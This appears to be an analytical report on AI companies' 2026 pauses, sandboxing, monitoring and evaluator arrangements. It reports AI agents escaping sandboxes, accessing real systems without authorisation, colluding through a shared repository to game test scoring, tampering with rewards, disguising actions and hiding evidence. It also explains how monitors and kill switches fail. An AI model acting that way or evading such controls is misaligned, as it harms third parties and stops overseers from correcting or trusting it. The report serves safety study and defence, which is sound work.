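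A company can change a limit that it sets for itself. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did, but the version introduced in February 2026 dropped this commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that this broke promises people had based important decisions on, and that flexibility is now the policy's basic principle. GovAI considers it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow in practice, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

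Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that society bears the combined risk from all developers, so if one company paused while careless competitors continued, the world could become less safe. The argument has some force, but it also shows that nobody is responsible for the total risk. Suppose society would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe from frontier AI, and each of five developers decides that 1% is acceptable for its own models. If the risks are independent, the combined chance is 4.9%, even though each company has met the 1% limit.

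The problem gets worse when companies judge only the risk they add to what others already create. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow this reasoning under certain conditions. Anthropic requires approval from its board and the Trust if the argument plays a major role in a decision. OpenAI may relax its safeguards after a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions slow the weakening of safeguards as companies respond to each other, but they don't set a minimum level of protection.

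To divide the total risk among developers, someone would have to choose an acceptable limit for the whole industry, estimate each company's contribution and have the power to hold each company to its share. The estimates would be rough, but dividing risk among a handful of companies is easier than dividing it among millions of tasks. Anthropic itself concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers have to make a case for their safety and whether that case is good enough.

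## What happened when AI companies imposed system-wide controls in 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped or restricted parts of their work several times in 2026, usually after an incident. Each time, the company had to decide how much to stop before it fully understood what had gone wrong. Some restrictions covered one kind of task, and others covered everything the company's strongest models did. Most of the public evidence comes from the companies themselves, which had reasons to present their decisions favourably.

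### Anthropic's April freeze

Developers train modern models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts practice tasks and receives rewards for good results. They call each task, together with its tools and scoring, an environment. If the scoring is flawed, the model can earn rewards by cheating and may learn to cheat in other work too.

In February, according to Anthropic, staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The company could tell roughly when the habit had begun, so it only had to go back to a copy of the model from three days earlier. It then changed the training environments and resumed training.

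By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of these environments for problems such as broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat, and reinstated each one only after repairing it.

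The freeze applied to every environment, but it mainly helped by making targeted repairs possible. Staff could inspect the environments individually because new ones had stopped arriving. That spring, Anthropic also made a wider effort to improve security, which took about 150 engineers away from product work and halted most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

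The inspections missed some problems. Human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer. To study the effects of such flaws, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, this model attacked systems outside its task, tampered with its own rewards and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. None of the public models Anthropic tested misbehaved as much. A flaw in one practice task can therefore cause harm in a very different task, so a company can't work out which later tasks to restrict just by tracing a problem to its source in training.

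### July: a risk with an apparent source

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. Among 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

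An outside partner had built the test environments, which were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the partner and Anthropic. Nobody properly checked beforehand that the environments were isolated, or monitored the runs as they happened. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but was given no limits on where it could look. Anthropic had also turned off the safeguards that stop its released models from hacking, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. The company later acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusion, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

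Anthropic had good reasons to focus on cyber tests, which reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, run many thousands of times, and often run without the usual safeguards. The company therefore chose mostly targeted measures. It paused the cyber tests and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments. It moved high-risk internal tests into stronger sandboxes and asked outside partners to verify isolation before every evaluation. By 31 August, both internal and external cyber tests were running again, though some training environments still needed human review.

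The company had already begun to broaden its explanation. On 30 July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment. A month later, it also blamed two faults in the models' behaviour. The models had explained away signs that they were on the real internet, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which had happened in January but went unnoticed until August. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for closer review. All four incidents happened in environments from the same partner, which made the source look even narrower.

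### October: the same habit in ordinary tasks

On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during ordinary tasks. According to Search Engine Journal, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form several times despite instructions to stop before the final step. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it. When a university's analysis tool returned an error, Mythos Preview exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server. In most cases, Claude met an obstacle and worked around it instead of stopping.

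On 18 July, five days before Anthropic paused its cyber tests, Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but nobody had thought to prohibit submitting forms. When Anthropic attributed the risk to the cyber tests, similar behaviour was already happening elsewhere, but the company didn't find the tip until 28 September.

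In August, Anthropic had looked beyond cyber tests, but only for sandbox escapes and misconfigured sandboxes. That search would miss a model that misused internet access it was supposed to have. Anthropic's view of the risk was therefore too narrow, because it concentrated on one class of task and one type of failure.

The company then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Previously it had done so only for some high-risk and cyber evaluations. It also dropped some public tests and moved others offline. It plans to keep the restriction until it can confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company's new tools blocked all the known cases. Blocking these cases is a minimum requirement, because staff already knew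 what they looked like, and it provides little evidence that the tools would catch behaviour nobody has seen yet.

The restriction has a drawback for safety as well as research, because Anthropic will learn less about how its models behave on live websites while its customers' agents continue to use those sites. Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products.

The July decision was defensible, although it wrongly treated cybersecurity as the common factor. The measures covered the area where the worst known harm had occurred, and cutting off every evaluation would have been hard to justify on the evidence available then. Anthropic considers the October cases much less serious than the cyber incidents, and the police system marked the false tip as spam.

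A better candidate is a task that the model can't complete as given, combined with access to outside systems. Many of the October cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. In two of the three incidents from July, Claude turned to real systems after it had trouble reaching its fictional target. A company could target its controls at this pattern, for example by checking that each task has a solution. But nobody has published how often models give up harmlessly on impossible tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the risk such a check would remove.

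### OpenAI's agents act together

The break-in at Hugging Face also began with tasks that agents couldn't complete. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices and describe what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

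OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all used the same software repository, which wasn't designed to stop its users from communicating. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, so they could get passing scores on impossible tasks.

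A targeted repair had already failed. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that agents left notes for one another in the repository during training in May, and that some used a flaw in it later that month to reach the internet. OpenAI took the repository offline and rebuilt it in early July. Within days, agents were communicating through it again by a different method. The repair had not removed the underlying weakness, that agents in separate sandboxes shared a service.

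OpenAI's monitoring also failed because the company, like Anthropic, had misjudged which activities needed the closest attention. It had concentrated monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and had not applied it to every run with tools. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know its agents were carrying out the attack.

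The investigation also shows why removing particular agents might have achieved little. One agent started the main message board, but others had set up a different board about five hours earlier. Another agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 21 had received no work that originated with this coordinator. Without it, the group would probably have been less organised, but many agents would have carried on.

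Some agents also ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the group. An investigator who judged each agent only by its own result would miss this contribution. Wijk and colleagues also found small-scale attempts by agents to disguise their actions in about 7% of the transcripts examined. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

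### From a broad stop to separate permissions

OpenAI began with a broad stop and then narrowed it, the opposite order to Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters immediately after the incident wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided separately whether each research job could safely resume.

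On 18 August, OpenAI also reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Many jobs involving Astra, which it suspected of reaching its highest cyber threshold, had to wait until they met a stricter security standard. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work in the move to the new environments. It later concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

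During these pauses, OpenAI extended its monitoring to more training runs and tests. The monitoring uses probes that pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, although the figure varies widely between jobs. If total computing power is fixed, the company can do about a sixth less work with those models, which over 66 days amounts to losing 11 days of work. By this rough calculation, permanent monitoring can eventually take as much computing power from research as a short pause does.

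The monitoring looks promising in one test. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI ran the new system on records of the Hugging Face incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded the system after the incident and knew what to look for, so a live test would be stronger evidence.

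### September: the alarm worked and the stop did not

On 20 September, a model in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. It had been searching for information about a person, but its search tool had returned unrelated results. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

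OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, although it already knew which gap in its network controls the model had used. Its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The incident disproved the first assumption, and the wide pause made sense because other jobs might have depended on it too.

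The company decided that it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further attack tests on the system. It also added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the breach. The halt lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI permanently stopped training the model involved, even though the model's rewards had correctly penalised what it did.

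In November, OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room to stop research jobs. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains that every request to run a model must carry the identity of an authorised job. Once someone withdraws the authorisation, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests, so a technical fault could halt a lot of harmless research.

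The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job. Part of the delay in September came from confusion about that decision, which a faster switch does not resolve. OpenAI's 30-minute rule addresses the confusion more directly, but the company had published it a month before the incident.

### Four layers at different stages

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October without live internet access. The agents now practise on a stored copy of web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company will keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not explained what those safeguards would be.

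This restriction is part of the approach OpenAI described in November, whose four layers are the model's alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. The company changes how much it relies on each layer as a model moves from research to use by employees and then by the public. During training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. If employees later give the model access to the wider internet, workplace messages and internal code, the company has to rely more on alignment and on controls on the surrounding system.

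Of the four layers, sandboxing depends least on recognising bad behaviour, but it is also the one OpenAI has to loosen as a model becomes more useful. A company that adopts the same four layers therefore can't assume it has the same protection at every stage. Strong isolation during a training run is little evidence that an agent with access to an employee's files is safe.

Alignment and monitoring could also fail together. Monitoring works better when a model states its intentions openly in its reasoning, and OpenAI tests how reliably its monitors can detect bad behaviour from that reasoning. A training mistake could weaken both layers if it taught a model to pursue the wrong goal and to conceal it. Anthropic's accidental training on written reasoning shows that such mistakes can happen.

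OpenAI's own testing agents found ways out of the virtual machines in the rebuilt sandboxes, as well as another way to communicate with one another. The company fixed flaws in the virtual machines and added monitoring for attempts to collaborate. These findings support the view of researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security alone won't prevent similar escapes. Anthropic says alignment training may not be enough by itself either.

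### A delay without an incident

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a different kind of restriction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. It wanted time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic said no safety incident had prompted the decision, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

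Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. The delay gives staff time to find problems in a new model before it can help build its successor. Because the delay covers all such research, the company doesn't need to know which projects are dangerous.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The difference is likely due in part to Anthropic continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime. If the estimate is about right, the delay's value depends almost entirely on how much Anthropic improves its security and alignment during the six weeks, because two or three extra days would give the rest of society very little time to prepare.

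### What each company knew, and when it could resume

The table compares the main restrictions.

| Restriction | What the company knew about the source | What it stopped | Condition for lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Many training environments had flaws, but it didn't know which | Changes to all production environments, for about a month | A rebuilt review process, with repairs to each flawed environment |
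| Anthropic, July | Cyber tests had an open internet connection | Cyber tests and, for several weeks, higher-risk training | Stronger isolation, real-time monitoring and new rules for partners |
| OpenAI, July and August | Agents had escaped and cooperated, and Astra might be dangerous | Code execution and internet tools at first, then some training, including two weeks on upcoming models | New security standards for each job and stronger evidence of alignment |
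| OpenAI, September | A model had used a particular gap in the network controls | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, for 11 days | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attack tests |
| OpenAI, since October | Alignment and monitoring were not reliable enough in general | Live internet access during frontier training | Better safeguards, not yet defined |
| Anthropic, since October | Models worked around obstacles in many kinds of web task | Live internet access in all internal evaluations | Confirmation that safeguards reliably catch such behaviour |
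| Anthropic, November | No particular incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks of further safety work |

The restrictions with the clearest conditions for lifting them mostly followed failures with a known cause. In September, OpenAI could close a specific gap and test the repair, so even a very broad halt ended in 11 days. The two bans on live internet access address a tendency that could appear in almost any task, and neither has an end date or a measurable test for lifting it. Anthropic has not said how often its safeguards must catch bad behaviour to count as reliable. Without such a figure, the company could lift the restriction too early under commercial pressure, or keep it for years because nobody can prove it is unnecessary.

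The April freeze was an exception. Anthropic didn't know which environments were flawed when it imposed the freeze, but it had a finite list of environments, so it could examine them one by one and reinstate each after repair. It has no complete list of the ways a model might misuse a live website.

OpenAI has proposed a more general rule, under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each agreed level of capability. It suggests that the criteria for the first level should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. It would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and that the company's chief scientist accepts that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier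 AI training* also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

The costs are harder to compare than the conditions. OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, but the company gave no figure. The 20% estimate for monitoring is the most useful number available, but it covers only computing power, not the time staff spend on alerts or the research they postpone. Neither company has estimated how much harm its restrictions prevented, so outsiders can't calculate whether a narrower or shorter restriction would have been better value.

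## How can a company tell whether its controls still work?

Anthropic plans to restore live internet access to its evaluations once its safeguards reliably catch misbehaviour. But a monitoring system keeps no record of the misbehaviour it misses, so a month without an alarm could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitoring stopped working. A company that knows which tasks are dangerous can find out by inspecting some of them by hand, but when the risk is diffuse, it doesn't know which tasks to inspect.

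Suppose a fleet of AI systems takes ten dangerous actions in a year. A monitor that catches a random half of such actions has about a one in a thousand chance of missing all ten. But a monitor that a software update has disconnected will miss all ten, leaving the same empty record as if the fleet had taken no dangerous actions. The company therefore has to test the monitor separately before it can learn anything from an empty record.

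Agents may also tamper with the record. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. CENTRY, the system that Banerjee and Raju propose, would also have trouble with such a gap, because it infers risk from differences between predicted and observed behaviour and can't respond to behaviour it never observes.

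### Who is responsible for each control?

Before a company can measure its controls, it needs to know how they might fail. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies three methods from other safety-critical industries to an AI coding agent working inside a frontier AI company. The company is a generic one, reconstructed from public documents, that already has sandboxes, monitoring and human code review. The paper examines how the company's staff could lose the ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

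They decided against fault trees, the method used for the syringe pump, because a fault tree traces an accident to failed parts, but people can lose control gradually while every part works. They also decided against numerical risk models because no catastrophic loss of control has happened, so there is no record for estimating the probabilities.

System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, or STECA, is a method for finding missing responsibilities. Engineers developed it for systems that are still being planned, so it needs only a description of how people intend to run the system. AI developers don't publish such a description, so the researchers compiled one from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. For each control, they recorded who acts, what they do, what they act on and how they find out whether it worked. They left a blank where the documents gave no answer. The method then compares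 the resulting requirements with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marks each one as met, violated or unknown. An "unknown" shows what the company would have to disclose before an outsider could judge.

The researchers recorded 21 control relationships and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents describe monitoring and access restrictions in some detail, but are much vaguer about who is in charge. Four duties had no named owner:

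- keeping the policy on what the model may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California's SB 53 requires
- pausing or restricting a model, or replacing it with a weaker one that staff trust more
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The documents also don't name anyone who writes the rules that the automated controls enforce, such as the list of commands an agent may run without approval. If staff keep adding exceptions, reviewers may approve each one without anyone considering what the rules now permit as a whole.

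Carlucci and colleagues also found that nobody is named who can pause or restrict a model already in use. That is a serious gap in an emergency, as OpenAI found in September when its staff were unsure whether to stop a training run themselves. Carlucci and colleagues further report that a senior safety officer can widen deployment by authorising temporary use of a model before a full audit, but that nobody has a matching authority to narrow it. This finding is less clear, because their own table lists restricting the scope of deployment among the same officer's decisions.

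### Orders that come too late

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines the orders that people and machines give one another. The analyst first lists the losses the company wants to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what. In this case, an oversight team and a software engineer control the agent, and the agent changes the company's code. For each order, the analyst asks whether a hazard could result if the order is not given, is given in the wrong circumstances, comes too early or too late, or ends too soon or lasts too long. Finally, the analyst works out why each of these might happen.

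An order to shut down an agent can go wrong in several ways. If nobody gives it, a harmful agent keeps running. If somebody shuts down a properly working agent halfway through replacing a database, the company may end up with neither the old version nor the new one. The order may also come too late because a warning was stuck in a queue, or because staff saw the warning but had to wait for approval. In both delays, every component did its job, so a search for broken components would not find the problem.

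Even an order given promptly may fail because other automated systems have already used the agent's code, or because the agent keeps its access through a stored credential after staff have withdrawn its permission. The researchers used one language model to generate about 250 such scenarios and another to sort them into about 30 types. They reviewed the results but warn that using models may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

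Delay is a particular concern because agents work quickly. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that people reviewed flagged cases about 30 minutes after an interaction ended. In half an hour, an agent that acts every five seconds takes 360 actions, and the payment fleet described earlier makes about 4,200 payments. If monitoring begins only when a session is complete, as it did in the systems OpenAI and Anthropic described publicly, an action at the start of an eight-hour job might wait eight and a half hours for review. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, and its September alarm came much sooner. Carlucci and colleagues recommend slowing the agent or holding back its output when review can't keep up.

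### Safeguards that wear down

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is based on the observation that ordinary work varies even when nothing is broken. The analyst describes what starts each activity, what it produces, what it needs and what regulates it, and connects activities wherever the output of one affects another. The analyst then examines what happens when several activities vary at once, each within its acceptable range.

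Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities: assigning work to the agent, writing code, reviewing and merging it, monitoring, providing computers and setting policy. Policy affects the first four at once, so a gradual change in policy can weaken them all together. Over several months, staff may grant more exceptions, leave the review rules unchanged while the amount of code grows, and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Each decision is reasonable, but they all reduce protection because they respond to the same pressure to get work done. Removing those monitoring rules also repeats the mistake of treating a lack of alerts as evidence of safety, since a rule against a rare danger will seldom catch anything.

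Small declines in several layers of control can combine into a large increase in risk. If four independent layers each miss 10% of dangerous actions, one in 10,000 gets past them all. If each layer's miss rate rises to 15%, about five in 10,000 get through, although a manager who looked at any one layer would see only a modest decline.

The researchers found three other ways that protection could weaken. A new model may arrive overnight while the monitoring is still calibrated for the old one. The agent's code and tests may gradually become the standard people use to judge its later work, so any bias in them becomes harder to see. And reviewers who read the agent's explanation alongside its code may check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. Giving reviewers more time wouldn't solve this problem, because the explanation influences careful readers too.

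FRAM assumes that everyone is doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it is poorly suited to an agent that deliberately evades its controls. It also normally assumes that technology behaves consistently, but the researchers had to drop that assumption for AI agents.

### What public documents cannot show

A company may have controls that its published documents don't mention, such as an experienced person in charge of pausing models. The documents can also name someone who has never paused a model and would hesitate to do so. FRAM in particular is meant for observing people at work, but documents only describe how the work should go.

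Carlucci and colleagues therefore present their findings as possibilities for a company to check. They haven't confirmed that any of these problems occur, and they don't rank them by severity because they have no data on how often things go wrong. Other analysts could reasonably draw the diagram differently and find different gaps. The figure of 50 is useless as a score for comparing companies, especially since a developer that publishes more gives analysts more to question.

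### Measuring the controls

A company can also use its own records to check regularly whether its protection is getting weaker. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking how much activity the monitoring covers, how long people take to act on alerts, how much code reviewers have to handle, and how well they review a sample of it. They also suggest tracking the number and age of permission exceptions. These figures show whether the controls are in use. To learn how often the controls catch what they should, the company also needs to plant test cases that safely imitate dangerous actions.

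| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of monitoring | Compare the actions monitored with a separate count, such as network or bank records | A high overall share can hide one team whose agents nobody monitors |
| Time to detection and to intervention | Record when the action happened, when the alarm came and when the agent stopped | An average hides the slowest cases, and undetected actions have no time at all |
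| Planted cases caught | Insert test cases into ordinary work without warning the reviewers | The controls may be good only at catching the kinds of case the testers thought of |
| Joint misses | Run each planted case through every layer, even after one has blocked it | A good stack has so few joint misses that a small test may find none |
| Overrides and dismissed alerts | Have a second person examine a random sample | The second reviewer may share the first one's assumptions |

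The count in the first row has to come from a source other than the monitor, because a monitor can't count actions it never receives. OpenAI reported that its monitoring covered about 99.9% of internal coding activity. If the payment fleet had the same coverage, about 200 payments a day would go unmonitored. The gaps at OpenAI were concentrated in unusual and local set-ups rather than spread randomly, so an agent in one of those set-ups might have been unmonitored all the time.

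Joint misses matter because layers that each look strong may miss the same cases, as the tests of AI judges showed. Dismissed alerts need their own check because a correct alert achieves nothing if a tired reviewer dismisses it. Suppose reviewers dismiss 1,000 alerts in a month, and a second look at a random 100 finds three that were real. The company has probably dismissed about 30 real alerts, although with a sample this small the number could be from about ten to eighty. A count of alerts alone wouldn't reveal this. For example, OpenAI's monitoring led to about 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months, but that figure doesn't show how many serious cases reviewers wrongly dismissed.

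### How many clean tests are enough?

If a control misses a fraction *p* of dangerous actions, the chance that it catches every one of *n* independent test cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *p*, the company needs enough tests to make this chance 5% or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p

To claim that the control misses fewer than 10% of dangerous actions, a company needs 29 tests without a miss. It needs 299 to claim less than 1%, and 2,995 to claim less than 0.1%. If it plans to allow one miss, it needs 473 tests to support the 1% claim. Twenty tests without a miss are consistent with a control that misses one dangerous action in eight.

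The tests must also differ from one another. If all 299 are small variations on one trick, the company learns little beyond whether the control catches that trick. The result also applies only to the system as it was during the tests. At ten planted cases a week, 299 cases take about 30 weeks. If the company replaces its model halfway through, half of the results describe a system it no longer uses. It would do better to run a full set of tests before each new model starts work and use the weekly cases to check for drift in between.

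Planted tests can't verify very low failure rates. To show that fewer than one payment in ten million goes badly wrong, the payment fleet would need to make about 30 million payments without a serious failure, which would take 150 days. The company can use real payments for this only if it would reliably notice a bad one. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the company can test each control and look for ways the controls could fail together, but it can't establish the overall probability by counting failures.

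### Evaluators inside the companies

A company that measures its own controls chooses the tests and has commercial reasons to want good results. Outside evaluators can help, but until recently they often needed the company's permission to report what they found. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public summary. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report after the test of its monitoring, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

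In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their offices with more freedom. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

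Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR staff had begun work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

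OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations whose tasks are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
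| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to records and saved versions of the model from that run; a second study of monitoring still needs agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

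Apollo's work is the most relevant to the problem of a record that shows no incidents. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will assess the claims that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI's safeguards during internal use and that the reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable. The first claim means little if the second is false, so it makes sense for one team to examine both.

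Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and whom the company hasn't approved in advance. None of the assessors can read the internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. These limits make drift especially hard to detect, because staff are more likely to mention a routine shortcut to a colleague than to write it into an official document. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

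Transluce will have to leave OpenAI's internal-only models out of its public report, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the full version. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its access falls short of that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's task is smaller than the one it had proposed. Mowshowitz objects more broadly that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could therefore study a model thoroughly without asking who has the authority to pause it.

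Both companies still choose their evaluators, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for access or reporting and no settled way to pay for the work. Carlucci and colleagues propose that developers publish summary figures on their controls and give the full data to a designated auditor in confidence, since a public list of monitoring gaps would help attackers. An evaluator with lasting access could track those figures from month to month, while one who stays for six weeks would have to rely on the company's past records to see whether its safeguards were weakening.

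## When is it justified to fall back on a few system-wide controls?

A company that has tested its controls must still decide whether to apply them to every task or only to those it considers risky. If it can't trace the risk to specific tasks well enough to target its controls, it may fall back on a few that cover every task. This is justified when the tasks that look safe account for enough harm in total to make controlling them worthwhile too.

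### The harm in tasks that look safe

Suppose a company's AI system carries out N tasks a year, which would cause an expected harm of H. The company flags a fraction f of the tasks as risky, and these account for a fraction r of the harm. It has a control that prevents a fraction e of the harm wherever it is applied, at a cost of c per task, including any useful work that the control delays or prevents.

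Controlling every task prevents eH of harm and costs cN. Controlling only the flagged tasks prevents erH and costs cfN. Controlling everything is therefore better when

e(1 − r)H > c(1 − f)N

The left side is the harm the control would prevent in the unflagged tasks, and the right side is the cost of controlling them. The flagged tasks don't affect the choice because the company controls them either way.

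Suppose a system does a million tasks a year with a total expected harm of $10 million. A control prevents 80% of the harm in the tasks it is applied to and costs $2 per task, and the company flags 5% of tasks. Controlling the other 950,000 tasks would cost $1.9 million, which is worthwhile unless the flagged tasks contain more than about 76% of the harm. If they contain half of it, controlling only the flagged tasks has a net benefit of $3.9 million, compared with $6 million for controlling everything. If they contain 90%, controlling only the flagged tasks is better, with a net benefit of $7.1 million.

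The company also has to check that the control is worth its cost. At $12 per task, controlling every task would cost $12 million and prevent only $8 million of harm. If the flags were no better than chance, controlling 5% of the tasks would cost $600,000 and prevent only $400,000 of harm.

### When the company doesn't know r

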